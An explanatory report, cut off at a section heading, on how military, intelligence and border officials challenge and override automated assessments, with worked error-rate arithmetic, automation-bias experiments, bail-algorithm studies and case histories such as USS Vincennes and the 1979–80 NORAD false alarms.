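# How national security officials can challenge and override automated assessments

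## Automated assessments and what overriding them involves

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and border services use software to propose targets, warn of incoming missiles, score airline passengers for risk and draft intelligence summaries. These judgements, which officials act on, are automated assessments. The programs that produce them are decision-support systems, which supply assessments or recommendations and leave the decision to a person.

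An override is a human decision to reject, change or stop the result of an automated assessment. To challenge an assessment is only to object and ask for another look, and the person who does so may have no power to change the result. The reviewer is the person whose job is to examine an assessment before or after someone acts on it. The reviewer's duties vary considerably by line of work.

### Four uses

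Target nomination is the use that outsiders know most about. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how an analyst would receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, the sources behind it and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. The analyst would then pick a target and ask for ways to strike it, and the software would propose pairings of aircraft and munitions. Overriding the nomination means removing the target from the list or holding it back until someone knows more.

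The list feeds into a longer human process, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders to send out aircraft.

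Officers have far less time to review a warning of attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missile in flight, and software combines the signals into an alert with a launch point, a number of missiles and a likely area of impact. The officer on watch has to judge whether the alert is real, and an intercontinental missile flies for only about half an hour. Overriding the alert means declaring it a false alarm. Pilots now face a smaller version of this task. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan reports that a US general credited AI with getting threat intelligence to the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. This makes crews safer, but if nobody examines a warning before it reaches the cockpit, the crew has to judge it themselves.

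Border services compare passenger records with watchlists and with patterns from earlier cases. The officer at the desk usually sees a match or a score, and less often the evidence for it. The officer can question, search or refuse the traveller, or let the traveller through despite the result. Police and security services rank suspects in a similar way. This use differs from others because the person assessed may be present and may know that the assessment is wrong, for example because the name on the list belongs to someone else. Redress is a procedure that lets such a person have the assessment examined and corrected.

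In intelligence analysis, the official receives the automated assessment as prose. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson described software that sifts through libraries of intelligence reports and drafts summaries or possible courses of action. A draft may not include a score that the official can question. If it omits the one report that contradicts the others, it still reads fluently, and the official can't see that anything is missing. Overriding the draft can mean anything from deleting a sentence to refusing to send it up the chain.

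### The Maven Smart System

The best-known military system of this kind is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took over.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says Maven brings satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for it in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target. In the same interface, the user selects the target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time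 to strike, orders the strike and watches the result. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, lets users ask questions about the data in ordinary English. Anthropic's Claude was used for this during the spring campaign against Iran. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon has since replaced Claude with models from other companies (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

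Two figures from the 2026 war with Iran turn up in almost every account of Maven, and both need some care.

The first comes from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who put the tally at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours at a briefing on 2 March (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). His opening statement credited months and in some cases years of planning and did not mention Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets that day. This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, which says that US forces worked that day from Central Command's long-standing target list. More likely, the software helped to sequence and schedule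 strikes on places that people had long known about.

The second figure is 13,000 targets in 38 days, which Caine gave on 8 April, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). Some later accounts, including Kane and Chaudhry's, report the number as strikes, but one target can take several strikes. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gives the same total, including more than 2,000 command and control targets and more than 1,500 air defence targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, tied Maven to all 13,000 in remarks that Breaking Defense covered in May. All of these counts come from the government that fought the war, and none of them separates the targets that software proposed from those that people had already listed.

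Caine classed 4,000 of the 13,000 as dynamic targets, meaning that they appeared once aircraft were already in the air. That number, about 105 a day, matters more for review than the total because nobody could have vetted those targets months ahead.

The system also reduces the staff needed. Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. He sells the product, but CSIS quotes an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 that also found a large reduction, with roughly 20 people matching the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. The saving in labour is real, but it leaves fewer people, with less time, who might notice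 something odd in a plan.

### Advice that settles the outcome

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Claude, for example, summarised information for the Pentagon but "can't pull a trigger", as Scientific American put it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons and, on Rosen and Anderson-Samways' reading, does not cover decision-support systems.

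Sankar also relies on this distinction and denies that AI picks the targets. That is fair but incomplete, because something has to determine which of several thousand objects an officer sees, and in what order. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes commanders using Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them by strategic importance.

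Suppose the software scans 5,000 buildings and vehicles and displays the top 60. The officer can reject any of the 60 but can't challenge the ranking of the other 4,940, because nobody sees it. A missile launcher ranked 300th is missed without anyone deciding to spare it, while a bakery ranked 12th with a high confidence score is presented as a target that somebody must find a reason to remove. Similarly, if the software offers three ways to strike and no option to wait a day, the officer has to think of waiting unprompted. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues more generally that operators keep their authority while ranking, framing and a faster tempo narrow the judgement they can exercise.

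An advisory system still differs from a weapon that chooses its own target. A person must act on the system's advice before anything happens, which is an opportunity to stop an error that doesn't exist once the weapon is activated. Whether that person does stop errors depends on what they are able to do.

### The six steps of an override

In practice, overriding an automated assessment takes six steps. Someone has to notice a reason to doubt the assessment, check it and raise it. A person with the necessary power then has to decide, and someone has to carry out the reversal and correct the record.

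In an invented case, a decision-support system identifies a warehouse on the edge of a port city as a store for attack drones. It ranks the building 12th of 60 targets for the next day, with 91 per cent confidence and a low estimate of civilian deaths. The evidence is an old database entry and four sightings of lorries of a type that also visits a drone factory.

The analyst who reviews the list notices that the newest image of the warehouse is seven months old. The analyst can tell only because the screen shows the image's date as well as the score.

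Doubt alone does not justify overriding the assessment, so the analyst looks for evidence. A new satellite image shows refrigerated trailers at the loading bays, and a colleague who knows the city finds that a food distributor took over the lease in the spring. These checks take fifty minutes. Rereading the four lorry sightings would have taken two minutes but would not have resolved the doubt.

Next the analyst marks the nomination as doubtful, attaches the image and sends both to the chief of the targeting cell. This is a challenge, but the warehouse is still on the list. The message has to arrive before the planners close the list at six in the evening, and the chief has to be able to understand it in about a minute.

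The chief, unlike the analyst, has the power to remove a target from the list. The chief weighs the new image against the old entry, considers whether the warehouse might hold both drones and frozen fish, and decides to remove it. If the chief had been asleep and the deputy had been unsure of their power to remove it, the warehouse would have stayed on the list by default.

By now a weaponeer has chosen a bomb for the building, and the draft orders assign the building to a particular aircraft. Deleting the building from the list may not change the weapon choice or the orders. To reverse the decision, someone has to tell the operations staff, they have to amend the order, and the crew has to confirm that it has the new version. If the aircraft has taken off, someone has to radio the crew.

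The last step is to correct the authoritative record, the official database from which planners work. This is easy to skip because the danger seems to be over. Unless someone changes the old entry, the software will find the same entry and the same lorries next week and nominate the warehouse again, perhaps to a different analyst. Other commands may hold copies that need the same change. Recording the reasons for the override lets others check later whether it was right.

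Approving the warehouse would have taken one click, but an override depends on six steps, any of which can fail. If each step succeeds nine times in ten and failures are independent, all six succeed about 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). This figure is only a rough guide because real failures cluster, as when a unit in a hurry rushes every step.

### Formal authority and working capacity

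An official has formal authority to override an assessment when a rule, an order or a job description gives them the power to reject it. Working capacity is the ability to use that power in a particular case, which requires time, evidence, skill and a way to reach whoever decides. The analyst in the example could find the error but could not remove the target. A general who signs 300 nominations an hour has the authority to reject any of them but an average of only 12 seconds to review each one.

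Officials often answer worries about military AI with the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a person has to act before the system's output takes effect. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave a similar assurance about authority when he said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Cooper also praised AI for doing in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. That speed affects people's capacity to catch mistakes, because they might have spotted one during some of those hours.

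Automation could also give analysts more time for doubt than they ever had. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, the effect depends on whether commanders use the time saved for scrutiny or for more targets. The signs from Iran point towards more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Other former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked, but that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. Defense One drew a similar lesson from the US strike on a school in Minab.

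Two targeting cells that require human approval for every strike can both truthfully report a human in the loop, even if their analysts have very different means of checking a target. In one cell, the analyst might have twenty minutes per target, fresh imagery from a separate source and a chief who can be reached by phone. In the other, the analyst might have forty seconds and only the software's own screen.

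To tell them apart, someone has to measure two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong assessments that reviewers override, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct assessments they override. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. If reviewers reject 30 of those 50, the catch rate is 60 per cent. If they also reject 19 of the 950 correct ones, the wrongful override rate is 2 per cent. A reviewer who rejected every nomination would have a perfect catch rate but would be useless, and each wrongful override may leave a real launcher able to fire.

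People can rely on a machine's output too much or too little. Automation bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments for decades, is the tendency to follow the output more than its accuracy warrants, and it lowers the catch rate. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject the output even when it is more reliable than the alternative, raises the wrongful override rate.

In live work, nobody knows which 50 nominations are wrong, so a supervisor can test reviewers with planted errors, which are deliberately wrong assessments put into the workflow to see whether reviewers catch them. If a cell catches three of twenty planted errors, its catch rate on that test is 15 per cent, even though it has a human in the loop.

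## When a human override reduces errors

Whether human overrides reduce errors depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch, and how many correct assessments they reject. A targeting cell that catches only three of twenty planted errors may still do more good than harm if it rejects few correct assessments, and a cell that catches twelve may add more errors than it removes if it rejects many.

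### The override condition

Let e be the share of automated assessments that are wrong, h the catch rate and f the wrongful override rate. If officials act on everything the software produces, their error rate is e. If reviewers step in, they miss some of the wrong assessments, which leaves an error rate of e(1−h), and they add new errors by rejecting correct ones, at a rate of (1−e)f. Review therefore lowers the total number of errors only if

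e·h > (1−e)·f

or, after dividing both sides by e·f,

h/f > (1−e)/e.

The right-hand side is the number of correct assessments for every wrong one. If the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, that number is 9, so reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong assessment as a correct one. If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. Put differently, more than half of all overrides must be right.

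Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong nominations and reject 2 per cent of correct ones. If 50 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong, they remove 30 errors and introduce 19, which cuts the total from 50 to 39. If a new model gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewers, working just as well, catch 6 errors but reject about 20 correct nominations, which raises the total from 10 to about 24. Even a reviewer who caught all 10 errors would have to reject no more than about 1 per cent of correct nominations to reduce the total.

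### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting errors in this way treats a bombed bakery and a missed launcher as equally bad. Suppose instead that acting on a wrong assessment costs k times as much as losing a correct one. The condition becomes

h/f > (1−e)/(k·e).

If k is 20 and the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the required ratio falls from 99 to about 5, so reviewers with a ratio of 30 are well worth having.

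| Share of assessments that are wrong | Required h/f, equal costs | Required h/f, wrong action 20 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 99 | 4.95 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49.95 |

A required ratio below 1 means that the software isn't good enough to act on unreviewed. Even a reviewer who rejected nominations at random would meet it. For 100 nominations at a 10 per cent error rate, acting on all of them leads to a loss of 10 × 20 = 200 units, while discarding all of them leads to a loss of only 90.

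In a single case, an override reduces expected harm when the chance that the assessment is wrong exceeds 1/(k+1), where k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong assessment than to override a correct one. If k is 20, the threshold is about 5 per cent. An analyst who has run out of time to check and still sees a one in ten chance that a warehouse holds food should therefore take it off the target list, even though the nomination is probably right.

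A commander has to choose the value of k, within the law, because statistics can't supply it, and the choice differs from one task to another. On a ship under missile attack, ignoring a real missile may be far worse than firing at a false alarm. If it is 20 times worse, k is one twentieth, and the required ratio rises to 1,980 when 1 per cent of alerts are wrong.

### Cadets, civilians and a decision aid

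There is very little evidence on how discerning military reviewers are in practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In May 2025, 236 cadets sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, the cadet received advice after answering and could then keep the answer or change it. Cadets were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested. Whether the advice was right was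 random.

For comparison, the researchers used 702 members of the public who had done the same task in an earlier survey in nine countries. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of switching answers after advice | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Switching when the adviser had extensive testing | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Switching when testing was still under way | 0.046 | 0.114 |
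| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice (same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. (Both rates are higher in the paper's descriptive statistics, at 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public, with a similar gap.) Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public barely reacted to this. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made little difference to either group.

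The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right. The paper's statistical model gives 8.3 and 18.2 per cent for rounds with wrong advice only, and these are the better measure of how often people were misled.

The 44 and 45 per cent figures almost certainly include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. They can't be the share of rounds in which people rejected good advice, because only about half of the advice was right, and 44 per cent of all rounds would be nearly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. Using these percentages as values of f in the override condition would be a mistake.

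In the experiment, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. Part of the reason may be that the cadets were better at the task and so needed advice less. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two options. The gap remained after controlling for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background knowledge of it, but the paper acknowledges that the experiment can't show that West Point's training caused it.

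The evidence has more basic limits too. The cadets were students who took a survey for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The public sample dates from 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadet sample from three years later.

Because half of the advice in the study was wrong, the override condition required a ratio of only 1, and the cadets lost little accuracy by sticking to their first answers. The same stubbornness could do harm if the adviser were wrong only once in a hundred times. The cadets also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst working through a ranked target list sees the software's answer first.

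In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the task to a public sample of 9,000 adults. Their main finding was that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people know more about it. People with the least background in AI switched to its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Telling people that the adviser had been extensively tested raised switching slightly. Half of the advice was right, so a higher switching rate is not in itself a sign of bias, but the pattern suggests that a short introductory course in AI could leave officers more deferential than no course.

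### Experiments in which people made the machine worse

A much larger body of civilian research compares people, machines and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. In tasks that involved choosing among set options, this loss was 0.27.

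The average combines two opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as with a decision-support system.

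Whether overrides reduce errors depends greatly on the reviewers, as an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows. The AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds, so the required ratio was about 2.7 in both tasks. People alone were 55 per cent accurate on the hotel reviews, and when they had the final say over the AI's answers, accuracy fell from 73 to 69 per cent. On the birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, and together with the AI they reached 90 per cent. To cut the AI's errors from 27 per cent to 10, the reviewers must have corrected at least 17 of every 27, a catch rate of 63 per cent or more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

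*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and drew 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, although the agreement with their earlier, manual review is reassuring.

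They also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both made the whole decision. This is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, but it fits the override condition, because a reviewer who repeats the machine's work with less skill is unlikely to achieve a high ratio of h to f.

Few of these experiments resemble work in which lives are at stake. Bail hearings come closer, because the judges are professionals and the decisions are real. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large American city where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it, and they rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, according to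 a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

These overrides are hard to judge because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Military reviewers face the same problem when a building is never struck and nobody learns whether it held weapons. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look worse merely for being lenient.

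Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding at random, so for them h was no greater than f in the override condition. Across all judges, discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, so neither factor explains their success. Angelova and colleagues attribute it to information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone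 arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more of the unrelated, low-risk defendants who came next.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, warns that the evidence in this area is thin. It cites a systematic review that rated the strength of the evidence as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Bail also favours the algorithm more than targeting does, because courts record thousands of outcomes against which to train and test it, while armed forces often never learn whether a nomination was right.

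### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, queries their transponders and guides missiles against them. About seven minutes after first detecting the airliner, the crew shot it down, believing it was an F-14 fighter. They killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

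The ship's sensors recorded the important facts correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily to about 13,000 feet and transmitting only a Mode III code, a type that airliners use. Yet in the last minute or so, several sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship. One of them called out falling altitudes over an internal circuit while the display at his own station would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed these reports on without looking at the display in front of him. The large screens that the captain watched could not show altitude in real time.

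The F-14 label came from a single reading early in the flight, when an operator picked up a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had pointed the query at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but the label stayed. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the remark, and nobody else questioned the label. The navy's doctors later suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit.

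*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the case as a bias against the machine and contrasts it with the US Army's Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which crews trusted the machine too much. It says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which overstates what the system did. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. The correct output that the crew rejected was the altitude and transponder data, which people had to interpret.

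Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crowe thought a correct altitude would probably not have changed the decision, because the captain had a few minutes at most, the aircraft was closing and had not answered warnings, and the ship would have kept treating it as "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems stronger, because a steady climb was the clearest sign that the aircraft was not diving to attack, and checking it took one look at a screen.

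The figure of 20 to 1 assumes that an override leads to restraint, as when an analyst takes a building off a list. But on the Vincennes, disregarding the machine's data led the crew to fire, so the harm an override can cause depends on what people do next.

### Whether better software makes reviewers a liability

Some military thinkers conclude that human approval will become a handicap. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras of the US Army War College compare future officers to the television character who can't wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt delivers them and starts hiding them in her clothes. They expect officers who can't keep up to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. People would appear to be in control while the software made the choices. Each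 delay would also make later recommendations more outdated.

If a wrong override does as much harm as a missed error, and the software errs 1 per cent of the time, overrides help only when people are more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong assessment as a correct one. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that figure rises to 999, and it is hard to see what training could make people ten times as discerning. They may even become less discerning as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

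Deference alone, however, would make review useless without making it harmful. If tired officers approve everything, h and f are both zero, and the number of errors is the same as it would be without them. For review to do harm, the officers must also reject correct assessments or cost valuable time. Let d be the cost of the delay, as a fraction of the value of a correct assessment. Review then pays only if

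k·e·h > (1−e)·f + d.

Suppose that k is 20, h is 60 per cent and f is 1 per cent. If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.12 and the loss from wrongful overrides is about 0.01, so review is worthwhile unless the loss from delay exceeds about 0.11. If the software is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the margin falls to 0.002, and almost any delay outweighs it. A five-minute check would then not be worthwhile against a mobile launcher that may drive away within ten minutes.

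Hill and Gerras have less evidence about how the software would perform alone. They quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like no more than a "stamp of approval". This is good evidence that a rushed reviewer adds nothing, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were wrong.

Defenders of review can accept the arithmetic but dispute the numbers that go into it, for example by arguing that some errors do more harm than a great many small losses combined. If a strike on a school is 1,000 times as bad as losing a correct nomination, the required ratio is about 1 even when the software errs only once in 1,000 recommendations. But this argument works only if reviewers can spot the serious errors. It supports close review of a few kinds of decision, such as strikes near schools or anything that could start a war,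 but not human approval of every low-stakes recommendation from accurate software, where the case for dropping the reviewer is strong.

The enemy can also change the error rate. An armed force may measure an error rate of 1 per cent in trials and then meet an opponent who has learned what the software looks for and builds decoys to match. Suppose, as before, that reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly reject 2 per cent of correct nominations. In an ordinary week of 1,000 nominations with 10 errors, they catch 6 errors but wrongly reject about 20 correct nominations, adding about 14 errors on balance. In a week when decoys push the number of wrong nominations to 200, they catch 120 and wrongly reject 16, reducing errors by 104. One such week in eight would justify keeping the reviewers, provided that the decoys don't fool them as well.

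Fear of deception can also mislead people. As Crowe noted, an attacker might transmit a civilian code or fly along a civilian air route to hide its identity, but a crew that reasons this way can explain away every sign that an aircraft is an airliner.

The best-supported argument for overrides is that people sometimes have information the software lacks. Such information distinguished the successful bail judges from the others. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives similar grounds for letting a judge override an algorithm: errors in its data and unusual facts about a case. This advantage may shrink as software draws on more sources, including facts that only analysts know today. Errors in the database are harder for the software to overcome, because it may score a target with high confidence from an entry that is years out of date. But an analyst who sees only what the software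 displays is no better able to tell that the entry is wrong.

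## Checking an assessment against independent evidence

Even an accurate confidence score doesn't show a reviewer which assessments are wrong. Suppose a decision-support system identifies 100 buildings as weapons stores, each with 91 per cent confidence, and the score is accurate, so 91 of them are. The reviewer reads the same lorry sightings and database entries that went into the score, and on that evidence the nine mistakes look just like the rest. Rejecting a few on a hunch would remove about ten real stores for every mistake, adding far more errors than it corrected.

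Reviewers can still do better than the software if it has weighed its data badly. Someone who sees the original photograph may notice a bakery sign that the software ignored. Reviewers may also have information that the software lacks, as the more successful bail judges did. A list of reasons for the software's assessment gives them neither advantage unless it leads them back to the original data.

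### What makes evidence independent

Evidence is independent of an assessment if a fault that makes the assessment wrong would not also make the evidence wrong. A radar image is independent of a photograph spoiled by cloud, because radar penetrates cloud. A lease record is independent of an old entry in the target database, unless someone compiled the entry from the lease. A second analyst provides an independent check only by working from other material, or at least by reaching a view before seeing the machine's answer, so agreement from a colleague who opens the same screen adds very little.

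Suppose 1,000 buildings are nominated as weapons stores, but 100 of them are not. Planners keep only the buildings that pass two checks, each of which confirms 90 per cent of real stores and wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the other buildings. If the checks are independent, 729 real stores (900 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 4 other buildings (100 × 0.2 × 0.2) pass both, so about 1 in 180 of the remaining targets is a mistake.

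If both checks draw on the same old database entry, the second merely repeats the first. Twenty innocent buildings then pass both checks along with 810 real stores, so about 1 in 40 of the buildings that pass is innocent. The planners see two ticks beside each of these buildings whether or not the checks are independent. More checks against the same entry would not remove any of the twenty.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. If the second check copies the first a share c of the time and otherwise works independently, the chance that both wrongly confirm an innocent building is

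p × (c + (1−c)p),

where p is the chance that one check does so. With p at 20 per cent, copying just a quarter of the time doubles the number of innocent buildings that get through, from 4 to 8. Out-of-date records are a likely source of such copying, and stale target data also figures in accounts of the strike on the school in Minab.

### How officers confirm a nuclear attack

Armed forces have taken independent evidence most seriously in nuclear attack warning. Sunlight or a fire on the ground can cause false detections by the infrared satellites that watch for launches, but not by the radars that track missiles in flight. Engineers call this use of two kinds of sensor dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described it to the US Senate as a fundamental feature of the American system. Its officers look for both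 signals before they treat an attack as confirmed.

Waiting for the second signal takes time, because the satellites should detect a launch almost at once but the radars pick up an intercontinental missile several minutes later. A missile from a submarine near the coast may leave much less time. The rule requiring a second signal has therefore never covered every precaution, and bomber crews could start their engines after only one.

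In 1980 the data went to four command posts. The main one belonged to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The others were the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the command centre in the Pentagon, and its alternate site. When something looked wrong, the duty officers at all four joined a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference would also include the president.

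The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that officers on these calls gave one rating for their confidence in the warning system and another for NORAD's view of the threat. In the late 1970s, a NORAD rating of medium or high led directly to a missile attack conference.

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 3,703 routine ones. Four incidents reached a threat assessment conference, and none had ever reached the third stage. An officer who dismissed every alarm in that period would have been right every time, so we can't judge from the record whether these officers would have recognised a real attack. The senators also asked whether the staff could have coped with a real attack that began amid false data.

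### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's live warning display showed a simulated Soviet attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the system automatically passed it to the other command posts. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defence Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident to the White House.

According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the warning was false. But some satellite and radar data reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's computer, and within sixty seconds officers there noticed that this data didn't match the warning. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles. The conference declared the warning false in under six minutes.

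Meanwhile, the false warning led NORAD to send up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The title refers to a story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary. In the story, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report first 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard this story second-hand and may have merged two incidents. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a similar call a month earlier, when a radar falsely reported a single missile off Oregon.

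NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the false alarm, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a $16 million test facility away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Before that facility opened, Brown assured President Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Yet test data passed as real on 5 March 1980 and again the next day, when an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. Staff spotted both errors immediately. On the second day, they had an open telephone line between the sites and had known about the test for 72 hours.

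### June 1980: a failed chip

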